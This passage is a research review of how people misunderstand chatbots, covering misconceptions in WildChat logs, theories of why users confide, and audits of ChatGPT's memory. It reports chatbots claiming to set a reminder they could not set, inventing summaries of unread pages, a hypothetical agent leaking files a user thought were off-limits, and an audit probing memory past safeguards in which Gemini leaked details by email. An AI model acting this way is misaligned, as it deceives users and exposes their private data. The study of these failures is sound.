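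The choice of method affects the results, because each method captures something different. A prediction test can reveal that someone knows what a chatbot will do even if they can't explain why. A drawing may reveal how someone explains a chatbot's behavior even if they can't predict it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, argue that agents will make these problems worse, because they act out of sight across a user's files and accounts. Their example is a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files named in a ".gitignore" list, which tells a version-control program what to skip. The agent may read them anyway and send confidential data to an outside company. The programmer might never think to mention this belief in an interview.

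### What people ask chatbots to do

Researchers can get around these problems by looking at what people ask for when no researcher is present. Someone who gives a chatbot a link and tells it to read the page seems to believe it can. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for requests like this in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

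WildChat suits this purpose because its creators published the chatbot's setup. It could not open web pages, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations. Any request that relied on one of these abilities was therefore based on a mistake about this chatbot, though it might have been reasonable with another.

The researchers began with 500 random conversations about programming and flagged 50 of them, but the people labelling the conversations often disagreed. If a user asks whether a program "works", for instance, it can be unclear whether they expect the chatbot to run it or just read it. In an expanded 2026 version of the study, the researchers dropped such cases and kept eight misconceptions that leave clearer traces. They then took all 11,429 WildChat conversations that were labelled as English and contained Python code, and used LLMs to pick out possible examples. Three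 researchers tested the definitions on 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.62 at first and 0.72 after they discussed and revised the rules, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM then proposed labels, one researcher checked every candidate conversation by hand, and three colleagues rechecked 300 of them. After the team removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 were left, of which 450 contained at least one apparent misconception.

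Four misconceptions accounted for nearly all of them:

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Chatbot explicitly stated a limit | Users who did it in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can read a web page | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 63% | 0% |

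The other four were rare. Users assumed the chatbot remembered an earlier session in eight conversations, had access to their own computer in seven, and knew the latest software versions in six. In five, they tried to wipe the conversation with a command such as "clear".

The most common mistake in these logs was expecting the chatbot to have web access, which fits the searcher picture from the interviews. However, the two studies involved different people, and a request is only indirect evidence of a belief. Some users may have been testing what the chatbot could do, and others may have pasted in a homework question without reading it closely. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call these mistakes "potential" misconceptions.

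The counts also don't measure how common each belief is. The screening will have missed some cases, and a belief only appears in a log if it leads to a request. The woman with epilepsy could be convinced that a chatbot remembers her diagnosis and never ask it to prove it. Many people could therefore hold this belief even though the count for memory is eight.

Unlike interviews, the logs show how the chatbot responded to the mistake. It sometimes corrected the user but sometimes played along. When one user asked for a reminder to phone somebody in two days, the chatbot replied that it had set one for 2pm, although it had no way to set reminders.

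Nobody who asked for an image did so again in a second conversation, but 26 of the 144 users who expected web access repeated the mistake. The researchers identified users by internet address, which is imperfect. A missing image is obvious, but an invented summary of a web page can look just like a real one. The belief in web access may have lasted, like the thermostat theory, because it seemed to work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who received a refusal may instead have left for a different chatbot, which would have removed them from the data whatever they believed.

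### Who decides what is a misconception?

It is easy to mark a request for web access as a mistake when the chatbot's settings are public. Claims about what LLMs are can be much harder to mark. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too. For Lin, a theory is "folk" because of how it explains things, regardless of how much the person who holds it knows. Typically someone takes one real feature of LLMs and treats it as the whole story. Lin discusses six cases:

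- *LLMs are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots.* They do learn by predicting the next piece of text, but further training changes what they produce, and the finished product may also use search and other tools.
- *They give the average of the internet.* A model learns a wide range of possible continuations. When its answers are bland, the cause is usually the operator's choices.
- *They only repeat their training text.* This happens with some passages, but most output recombines patterns from many sources.
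- *They remember everything about me, or nothing.* The answer depends on which layer of the product one means.
- *Safety training is a filter that one could remove from a neutral core.* This training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge, and the model was never neutral to begin with.
- *They think like humans, or they understand nothing.* Lin takes a position in between.

Lin treats the parrot as a misconception, although it was the most sophisticated picture in Zhang and colleagues' interviews. The two views are compatible, because someone can correctly describe how a chatbot produces a reply and still badly underestimate what it can do. The six people who described a parrot were explaining how a reply is produced, and they got the main steps right. Lin objects to the further inference that a text-predicting system can't do anything impressive, and cites GeneGPT, which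 gave an LLM access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

Lin's judgements are open to challenge, sometimes on practical points. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation running a generative AI system will probably have access to what they enter. This warning is about right for ordinary consumer chatbots, because their operators keep logs. Lin counts it as an example of the confusion about memory because it doesn't distinguish between products that store data differently.

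The disagreement is deeper about reasoning and understanding. CNTI considers it inaccurate to say that chatbots "know", "understand" or "think", and states that their answers come from patterns and algorithms rather than reasoning. Lin, however, credits current models with multistep reasoning and "functional understanding" within limited domains, by which Lin roughly means that they can use information appropriately across tasks. Someone who says that a chatbot reasoned through her tax question therefore has a misconception by CNTI's standard, but may well be right by Lin's.

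Lin also says that LLMs have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions, and no conscious experience. Lin's reasons include that they have no body, do not keep learning while in use, and lack a stable internal state. Philosophers dispute whether understanding requires any of these things. If understanding something just means being able to use it correctly in many situations, Lin's evidence of competence is evidence that the models understand. If it requires experience, that evidence doesn't settle the matter, and "functional understanding" may be a misleading name for skilled performance. Distinguishing two senses of "understanding" makes Lin's claim clearer, but we still don't know which sense a user has in mind. CNTI noticed that some interviewees used words like "think" only as a shortcut.

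Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by asking what a person expects to happen. They can check whether a chatbot's summary matches an article without deciding whether the chatbot can "read" it. In one WildChat conversation, a user gave the chatbot a link to a page of technical documentation and received a list of its "key points", but the list described a different method from the one on the page.

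## Three explanations of why people confide in chatbots and follow them

The WildChat user who asked about the technical documentation may have relied on those "key points" because they believed the chatbot had opened the page. They may have doubted that it had, but accepted the list because it read like a reply from a helpful colleague. Or they may have been in a hurry and preferred a summary that might be wrong to reading the page.

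Similar reasons could lead the woman with epilepsy to type in her diagnosis. She may think the conversation will vanish, she may be responding to a chatbot that asks kindly, or she may need to know about her job and have nobody else to ask. This section calls these explanations mistaken belief, automatic social response and constrained choice. Psychologists, computer scientists and marketing researchers developed all three before LLMs existed, mostly by studying other technology. The explanations differ on what would make people more careful.

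### Mistaken belief

People who act on a wrong picture of a system may reveal things they would otherwise keep to themselves and trust advice they would otherwise question. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash made a detailed case that people do act on their picture of a system. To learn why people ignored standard security advice, such as installing antivirus software, Wash interviewed 33 home computer users in the United States. He identified eight folk models (roughly what other researchers call folk theories) in their answers, four about viruses and four about hackers.

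Some interviewees thought a virus was badly written software that could cause trouble only if they downloaded and ran it. They saw little point in antivirus software because they could avoid suspicious downloads. Others thought hackers went after "big fish", meaning rich or important targets, and had no reason to bother with an ordinary family's computer. If these beliefs had been true, following much of the security advice would have been a waste of effort.

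The beliefs left people open to botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals take over and use to attack others. The criminals want the machine and its internet connection, whether or not the owner is rich. A chatbot user might similarly say that nobody would bother to read her chats. She may be right that no employee is curious about her, but a memory feature can still record her diagnosis.

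A technically incorrect belief can still lead to good security decisions, as Wash and Rader (2011) pointed out in *Influencing Mental Models of Security*. Someone who wrongly thinks that strangers can search everybody's chats will keep a diagnosis out of them. *Too Much Knowledge?* (Wash and Rader, 2015), a later survey, found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report protecting themselves. A vague picture, like the "magic" that some of Zhang and colleagues' participants drew, may therefore leave people less careful than a definite but wrong one. But the survey relied on people's own reports, and someone with little interest in computers might have both weak beliefs and lax habits.

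The best-known theory of how such beliefs affect influence comes from Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 article *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They argued that people learn over a lifetime how others try to persuade them. When someone tries, people draw on what they know about persuasion, the persuader and the topic. Suppose a car salesman asks a customer about her children, then recommends a larger car. She may know that friendly questions are a sales technique, that he works on commission, and that the larger car is no safer than the one she came for.

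Friestad and Wright describe a "change of meaning" that happens when someone recognises a persuasion tactic. For example, a customer might take a salesman's question as small talk until she realises it is part of his sales pitch. She may then become more distant or start to judge how good he is at selling.

To react this way, she has to know that somebody is trying to persuade her. Someone who leaves the operator out of her understanding of the chatbot, as Wang and colleagues' participants did with ChatGPT, has nobody to suspect of wanting to sell her anything. If the mistaken-belief explanation is right, users follow a biased recommendation because they think it is impartial, and they would treat it differently if they knew it was biased.

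In Friestad and Wright's model, people who recognise persuasion use what they know to get what they want from the encounter, and they don't always resist. A customer who wants a car may recognise a skilful sales pitch, enjoy it and still buy the car. Knowing a chatbot's purpose could therefore make people more selective without making them harder to persuade overall, which is one reason the results of experiments with notices are hard to predict.

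People also have to remember what they know at the right moment. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, compared people in the role of a customer with people who only observed the sale. Unless the salesperson's ulterior motive was obvious, the customers were less suspicious than the observers, because they were busy with their side of the conversation. A chatbot user composing her next message is busy in the same way. If a warning she read last week doesn't change what she types, her beliefs may have no effect on her behaviour, or she may just not have thought of the warning.

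### Automatic social response

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described one of the first chatbots in a 1966 paper, *ELIZA*. The program looked for keywords in what a person typed. It then used a rule for the highest-ranking keyword to split the sentence into parts and insert some of them into a ready-made reply, changing "my" to "your" where needed. If it found no keyword, it gave a stock answer such as "Please go on" or returned to something the person had mentioned earlier.

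The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, although it had no purpose in asking.

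In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum wrote that the program showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". He still expected the illusion to disappear once somebody explained such a program in plain language, and he meant the paper to do this for ELIZA. He assumed that users had a mistaken belief and that a good explanation would correct it.

Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum was much less hopeful. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested setting up the system so that he could read everyone's conversations, people accused him of planning to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that they were talking to the computer as if it were a person.

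Both stories have another possible reading. The secretary may have wanted privacy from her boss, who was in the room. The people who objected to his plan knew that a person would read their words. Someone who locks a diary has similar worries and doesn't think that the diary is listening. But unlike a diary, ELIZA answered, and the automatic-response explanation is about what happens when a machine answers.

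Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly" apply social rules to computers. They took the term from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it for behaviour in which a few familiar cues trigger a habitual script and people overlook information that doesn't fit. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz describe an experiment in which people at a photocopier were asked to let someone else go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason given. When the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, because the request sounded like one with a reason even though the added words explained nothing.

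In the best-known of the computer experiments, a computer tutored people, tested them and then praised its own performance. Some participants rated the tutor on the same computer, some on another computer across the room, and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave the tutor better ratings than the others did, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks than when a stranger does. The experimenters had chosen experienced computer users, who firmly denied that they were being polite to a machine.

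Other experiments found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers and worked harder for a computer that had helped them than for a different one. Flattery from a computer pleased people as much as praise they believed to be sincere. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism, a sincere belief that the computer has human qualities, could not explain these results. On their account, someone can respond socially to a chatbot without believing it has a mind, so convincing them that it has no feelings would not change the response.

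Participants might also have been thinking of the programmer, a person who might deserve politeness. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving everyone an identical interaction with a computer but telling some participants that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people dealing with a computer aren't ordinarily thinking of its programmers. If chatbot users likewise respond to the chatbot itself, they may never wonder what its operator wants.

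*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) reports the experiment closest to confiding in a chatbot. A computer asked people a series of personal questions. For one group, it revealed something about itself before each question, while the other group got only the questions. For example, the computer explained that it could run at up to 266 MHz, but that 90% of users never needed such speeds, so it was rarely used to its full potential. It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?"

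People who had received this kind of information disclosed more. People usually respond to a confidence with one of their own, and they seemed to do the same when a computer told them about its processor. Moon also varied the order of the questions and found that people were more open when the computer began with easy ones and worked up to intimate ones, as two people getting to know each other would. However, the statement about unused potential also introduces the theme of disappointment, so part of its effect might come from helping people think of an answer.

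In a second experiment, Moon found that an intimate exchange with a computer could affect how people behaved in later dealings. If such an exchange also makes people more open to the computer's suggestions, a chatbot that gets someone to talk about her epilepsy may gain influence over which pill box she buys. The review in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports mixed results from later tests of whether chatbots can get people to open up by revealing something about themselves.

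The claim that these responses are mindless is hard to test, because asking people what they think of a computer makes them think about it. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers varied whether a health website showed a humanlike character and how interactive the site was. They measured considered belief by asking how human the site seemed, and mindless responses by asking how well words such as "friendly" and "likeable" described it. They found evidence only for mindless responses. But those words may not show that people were responding to the site as a person, since people also call cafés friendly. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, Xu, Chen and Huang compared the two mechanisms for several technologies and also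 found that mindless responses explained more than considered beliefs did.

Beliefs still make some difference. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had people talk to an interviewer labelled as either human or computer. Participants made more effort to engage or appease the "human", even if they also responded socially to the "computer". The automatic response may also wear off. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment and found that people were no more polite to the computer they had worked with. Heyselaar suggests that Nass's theory, "computers are social actors" (CASA), may hold only for new technology. If so, people may stop treating chatbots as social partners after using them for long enough, although a chatbot gives people far more to respond to than a 1990s tutoring program did.

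Langer's photocopier study suggests another limit. When the person asking had twenty pages to copy instead of five, 24% of people agreed with or without the empty reason. People seem to respond automatically when little is at stake and to pay attention when a request inconveniences them. An automatic response might therefore explain why someone thanks a chatbot or tells it about her weekend, but not why she tells it something that could get her fired.

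### Constrained choice

The woman may know fairly accurately what the operator stores and feel no bond with the chatbot, but still tell it about her epilepsy because she thinks the answer is worth the risk. Researchers call this weighing the "privacy calculus". According to *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026), people compare the drawbacks of disclosure, such as embarrassment and loss of privacy, with benefits such as money, closeness or a more personal service, and disclose if the benefits are larger.

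Dinev and Hart (2006) tested a version of this in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, using a survey of 369 people. Those with more privacy concerns were less willing to give personal information online. But trust in the internet and a strong interest in what it offered made people more willing, and together these could outweigh the perceived risk. The same logic applies to following advice. CNTI's interviewees seldom clicked on a chatbot's links, and some may have decided that an occasional error would be less trouble than checking every answer.

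A trade-off would also help explain the "privacy paradox", the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and what they then reveal. In an early demonstration, *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (2001), Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt had 171 people shop online with the help of a simple ancestor of today's shopping chatbots, an animated sales bot that asked them questions. Most participants had said that privacy was important to them, yet most of them answered the majority of the bot's questions, including highly personal ones. Which privacy statement they had seen made no difference to how much they revealed.

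Participants may have thought that better recommendations were worth a few personal answers. But the researchers stress that the conversation drew people in, which sounds more like an automatic social response. They also noted that a mention of European privacy law seemed to make people feel safe, perhaps because they overestimated how far the law protected them. The experiment shows that stated concern is a poor guide to behaviour, but its results fit any of the three explanations.

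Daniel Solove (2021), a legal scholar, argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* that people don't contradict themselves when they say they value privacy but still disclose personal information. Saying they value privacy expresses a general attitude, while answering a question on a particular site is a decision about a specific risk. A woman who cares a great deal about medical privacy can still decide that a particular medical question is worth asking.

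Some results are harder to explain as people weighing risks against benefits. In *Strangers on a Plane* (2011), John, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people were more willing to admit to sensitive and even illegal behaviour on an unprofessional-looking website headed "How BAD are U???" than on a sober university one. Careful attention to the risks should have made them warier of the unprofessional site. Themistocleous and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people often misjudge the balance of risks and benefits.

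They found a similar mixture in their own experiment, in which they asked 1,276 people 18 personal questions on subjects such as drug use and medical conditions. Participants revealed more when the questionnaire included a reason for the questions, as a calculating person might. They also tended to do what they were told most other people had done. They may have been imitating others, or may have taken other people's openness as a sign that answering was safe.

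The privacy calculus assumes that people have a real choice. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) challenged this with a telephone survey of 1,506 American adults. Ninety-one percent disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies collecting information about them without their knowledge. Fifty-eight percent agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little of it. The researchers called these people resigned. Resigned people don't regard the deal as fair, but they hand over data because they think refusing would achieve nothing.

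Hargittai and Marwick (2016) heard much the same from 40 young adults in focus groups for *"What Can I Really Do?"*. Participants understood many of the risks of sharing information online and took some precautions, but felt that they would eventually lose their privacy whatever they did. Draper and Turow (2019) argue in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with privacy policies too confusing to be useful. The chatbot rules described earlier, under which a deleted chat can survive in several other places, could also encourage it, even if nobody intended that.

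People who willingly give up privacy and people who are resigned to losing it can look identical, since both will type a diagnosis into a chatbot. They should behave differently when they are offered a workable way to refuse. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The analytics company Flurry estimated that a large majority of users refused. Many of them had put up with tracking for years, and they turned it down when refusing took one tap and had no obvious downside. That fits resignation better than willing acceptance, although some of them may have learned from the prompt that tracking existed.

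Chatbots have no exact equivalent. A temporary chat is easy to start, but the operator may still keep a copy for a while, and the user loses any benefit she gets from the chatbot's memory. Her other options may be worse. A lawyer costs money, her neurologist may have no appointment for weeks, and asking the personnel department would reveal the diagnosis to the people she is worried about.

### What would change people's behaviour

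The explanations predict different results when one thing changes and everything else, including how useful the chatbot is, stays the same.

| Change | Mistaken belief | Automatic social response | Constrained choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a false belief | Users reveal or follow more or less, depending on the correction | Little changes, even if users accept the correction | Little changes, unless the correction makes the risk look much larger or points to a workable alternative |
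| Designers remove social cues, such as a name, small talk and expressions of sympathy | Little changes, unless the cues had produced the false belief | Users return fewer confidences and follow less advice, though they may also feel less embarrassed | Little changes |
| The operator's incentives or the user's controls change | Nothing changes until users find out | Nothing changes while the conversation feels the same, even if users know | Users who know about it adjust if the deal has become better or worse; resigned users act if a control is easy and seems to work |

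If correcting users' beliefs about a chatbot doesn't change their behaviour, that is evidence against the mistaken-belief explanation only if users understood the correction, believed it and remembered it while typing. Even then, the result doesn't favour automatic social response over constrained choice, because a correction should change little under either explanation. To distinguish between those two, researchers need to vary the chatbot's social cues or offer users a better alternative.

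A user who thinks every employee of the company can read her chats overestimates the risk, so an accurate explanation should lead her to reveal more, while someone who underestimated the risk should reveal less. A study that averages their answers could find no overall change, even though both acted on their beliefs.

The effect of removing social cues is the least certain. A social partner can encourage people to confide, but can also judge them for what they say. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (conversational user interfaces, which include chatbots) cites research on talking computers which found that a stronger sense of someone being there can make people feel more judged (Cox, 2025). In one experiment it describes, people were more willing to disclose shameful things to a voice without a body than to an on-screen figure or a human interviewer. If people revealed more to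 a chatbot after its designers removed its friendly name and face, this could still be a social response, because they would have less reason to fear being judged.

Changing an operator's incentives can also change what the chatbot writes. If an operator starts earning a commission on pill boxes and the chatbot begins to recommend them more enthusiastically, more users may buy them only because the sales talk is better. To find out whether knowing about the commission matters, researchers have to keep the recommendation word for word the same and tell only some users about the commission. To test a control, they have to make sure that users know it exists and that it doesn't make the chatbot less useful. Otherwise people may ignore it for reasons unrelated to resignation.

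### More than one explanation at a time

The three explanations can apply to different parts of the same conversation. The woman with epilepsy may open the chat because she can't afford a lawyer. She may mention her diagnosis because she believes she can erase it by deleting the chat. When the chatbot replies that this must be a stressful time, she may tell it about a seizure she hid from her family, which is irrelevant to her legal question. Correcting her belief about deletion might persuade her to leave out her diagnosis, but she would still ask the question and might still respond to sympathy.

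One of these influences can also produce another. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that fluent, polite and attentive replies lead users to assume that a chatbot is competent and that it "knows" or "cares". If they are right, social cues create a mistaken belief, and users act on it. Removing the cues would then change users' behavior, as the automatic-response explanation implies, but so would correcting the belief. To tell whether cues affect behavior directly or through beliefs, researchers have to measure what users believe as well as what they do.

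Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople whose aims come from the organisation that deploys them. They also think ignorance can sustain trust, because users feel more comfortable when they don't know how a company uses their data. If so, a more open operator might lose some of its users' trust even while treating them better. Their article makes an argument without presenting new data. The comparison with salespeople also fits some chatbots better than others, since an operator that earns its money from subscriptions may gain more from advice that keeps customers satisfied than from any single sale.

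Having no other options can also lead people to form beliefs. Someone who has nobody else to ask about her health may comfort herself by thinking that the chatbot doesn't store what she tells it. Her survey answers would seem to support the mistaken-belief explanation, although she would have disclosed the same information without that belief.

Cox combines users' beliefs, the chatbot's social cues and the privacy calculus (weighing risks against benefits) into one account. In this account, people disclose less when they expect the chatbot to judge them, and a kind tone could lead them to disclose more by lowering the risk they see. This reasonably describes people who think about how the chatbot will react. It fits Nass and Moon's participants less easily, since they denied having any social reason for what they did.

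The explanations conflict when someone uses one of them to account for a whole effect. If people are polite to a computer only because they think it has feelings, Nass and Moon are wrong. If people reveal a diagnosis only because a friendly reply set off a habit, they were not weighing the benefits. The conflict also matters in practice, because an operator that believes its users are mistaken will write clearer notices. If users are responding to a warm manner, clearer notices won't help much, and the operator would have to change how the chatbot talks. If users have no good alternative, the operator would have to offer one, such as a chat that is just as useful and leaves no copy on the company's servers.

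## Do beliefs about memory change what people reveal?

Memory is useful for testing the mistaken-belief explanation because researchers can compare what people think a chatbot keeps with what it actually keeps. If people confide in chatbots because they think their words won't be kept, those who think this should reveal more than those who don't, and they should become more careful once they learn otherwise. Plenty of evidence now shows that people's beliefs about chatbot memory are wrong or incomplete. It is much less clear whether those beliefs affect what people type, because hardly anyone has tested this in an experiment.

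### Four pictures of one feature

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how chatbots remember, focusing mainly on ChatGPT's memory feature. Participants understood the feature in four different ways.

Many participants thought of a chatbot's memory as a buffer, a temporary store that empties when the chat ends. People who believe this may start a new chat when the chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. One participant's chatbot kept rewriting code to fit the first requirement it had received, and the participant solved the problem by starting "a completely new environment". A new chat helps because it begins without the old text. Saved memories still carry over, but someone who opens new chats only to fix bad code may never notice them, and may conclude from the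 fix that nothing carries over.

Other participants thought of memory as an extension of the training data. One wondered whether the company relabelled old chats and fed them back into the model, and worried that this had been going on from the start. A third group thought memory actively processed conversations and picked out what mattered. One participant with a software engineering background imagined the chatbot analysing a conversation, extracting the points it needed and storing them in a separate "memory", which is close to how saved memories work. The rest, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, had no clear idea how memory worked.

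The researchers call the buffer picture a misconception. That is correct if memory is on, but participants also used other chatbots, such as Kimi and Doubao, and one was unsure whether there was a memory feature at all. If memory is off, the buffer picture correctly predicts what the chatbot will know in the next chat.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also argue that people with the buffer picture are more likely to disclose sensitive things. This is plausible, but the interviews didn't test it, and one participant who thought that memory existed within a dialogue "but not across dialogues" still withheld any significant personal data. Someone can believe that a chatbot forgets yet distrust the company that runs it. Participants with different pictures kept bank details, ID numbers or political views to themselves. The software engineer, whose picture was among the most accurate, doubted that deleting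 a memory on screen would remove it from the company's database.

### What ChatGPT saved

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the memories ChatGPT had saved about its users. Eighty regular users used their right under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to request a copy of their personal data, then donated the files to the researchers. The files record each time ChatGPT updated its memory, so the researchers could match each saved memory with the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 users.

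Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request. They searched for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". This misses requests with other wording, such as "keep this in mind", and the terms they list are all English, although most of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if they detected only one in five requests, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the memories without being asked. Those memories weren't necessarily unwanted, since some people leave the feature on because they like it.

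GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the contents of the memories. By its count, 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants. The model also labelled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, most often a wish or a goal.

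Two of the researchers checked a random 100 memories by hand. They agreed with each other about personal data 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o's labels only 74% of the time. The 28% figure is therefore a rough estimate. If every disputed label were wrong in the same direction, the true share could be almost zero or more than half.

Agreement with GPT-4o on psychological information was 93%. But most of the seven psychological categories are rare, so someone who answered "no" every time would have agreed with it about 90% of the time. The categories are also broad, covering both a user's fear of failure in major career decisions and a note that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas.

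Most of the memories were faithful to what users had typed. When GPT-4o compared them with each user's history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some slightly overstated what the user had said, as when a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana."

OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. A user who read and believed this could therefore have had good reason to think, wrongly, that ChatGPT had not saved her diagnosis.

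In a larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined chat histories donated in February 2026 by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories of 766 users contained 7,051 memories. Zaman and Hoque searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu for requests to remember something, allowing for misspellings, but found no such request behind 95% of the memories. The first study's English search terms are therefore unlikely to explain its result.

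According to Zaman and Hoque, 41% of the memories contained health information, but most of these were about things like age, gender or occupation. Llama 3.3, the Meta model that did the labelling, gave more than half of these health memories its lowest privacy risk score, meaning no risk. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions, such as HIV or mental illness, were the main concern in about 4% of all memories. Two people reviewed 200 of the labels and judged 94% of them correct, but they were checking the model's answers and reasons, which makes it easier to agree than labelling the memories from scratch.

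The researchers also argue that memory disproportionately retains high-risk details, but in their own data the model rated nearly the same share of conversations (3.62%) and memories (3.63%) as high or extreme risk. They write that people shared health details on the assumption that a chat was temporary. The histories show only what people typed, so they can't confirm what people assumed.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. The newer summary, which a background process updates from many chats, may keep more or less information than that list.

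Users can keep mistaken beliefs about a chatbot's memory partly because they get so little feedback. One person Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed complained that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but not which memory it was using. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, the "memory updated" message didn't always appear.

### A diagnosis in a deleted chat

Suppose the woman with epilepsy mentions her diagnosis to ChatGPT while its memory and training settings are on. ChatGPT saves the diagnosis as a memory, and she deletes the chat that evening. The table lists the places where the diagnosis could be under OpenAI's rules of autumn 2026.

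| Place | After she deletes the chat | Where a picture goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model she is using | Holds nothing, because the chat never changed it | Training data: she expects this model to have absorbed the diagnosis |
| Her chat history | The chat disappears at once | All the pictures allow for this |
| Saved memory | The diagnosis stays until she deletes it separately | Buffer: she expects nothing to outlast the chat. Training data: she expects that nothing can remove it |
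| OpenAI's logs | OpenAI schedules erasure within 30 days, with some exceptions | Buffer: she expects no copy. Active processor: she expects only selected points to survive, but the log has her exact words |
| A later model | OpenAI may have used the chat in training | Buffer and active processor: she doesn't expect this. Training data: she is right that it can happen, but the new model won't keep a file on her |

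If she has no idea how memory works, she makes no wrong prediction, but she also has no reason to open the memory settings, where she could remove the saved diagnosis. The idea that memory is a buffer is wrong in three places, but it seems right when she deletes the chat because the chat disappears from her screen.

The table describes OpenAI's rules, and a product may not behave as its operator's rules imply. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit published in November, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. The researchers invented two people and gave them unusual personal details that a model would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they worked these details into conversations, then tried to get the chatbots to reveal them, sometimes by asking directly and sometimes with questions meant to get around the products'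 safeguards.

On average, the memories users could see contained about 20% less than the products had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the chatbots revealed, but all five still revealed some details, including ones about health and self-harm. The woman might therefore be wrong to think her diagnosis is gone, even after she deletes both the chat and the saved memory. Because the audit used only two invented people, it can't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

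A chatbot can also leak a detail before she deletes it. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send email, it passed stored details to an outside recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. They also pasted in text that happened to contain words like "remember", as a forwarded email might. This made Copilot store 25% more personal information and Claude 15% more. A search for the word "remember" could count such a message as a request, so the 4% in Dash and colleagues' study may include some memories that nobody asked for.

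Users can also keep sensitive details out of their messages in the first place. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved such details without being asked, so they built a tool called Attribution Shield. It predicts what ChatGPT would save from a message and suggests a version that doesn't link the sensitive part to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The researchers report that over 94% of the rewritten messages prevented the link.

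This protects people whatever they believe about memory, but it may make the answers worse. The researchers scored how close the rewritten messages were in meaning to the originals, with 1 meaning identical. The averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.59, depending on the model and how they had prepared it. The woman could ask in general terms whether employees have to tell their employers about epilepsy, but if the question leaves out that she drives a delivery van, the answer could be wrong for her.

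### Expecting a memory that isn't there

People can also reveal too little because they wrongly think a chatbot remembers something. The woman may tell Claude about her epilepsy in March and ask it in June which cold remedy to buy. If she assumes it remembers, she may not mention the epilepsy again. But Claude leaves health out of its saved memories by default, so unless it searches the old chat, its answer won't take her condition into account. Some cold remedies can be risky for people who have seizures.

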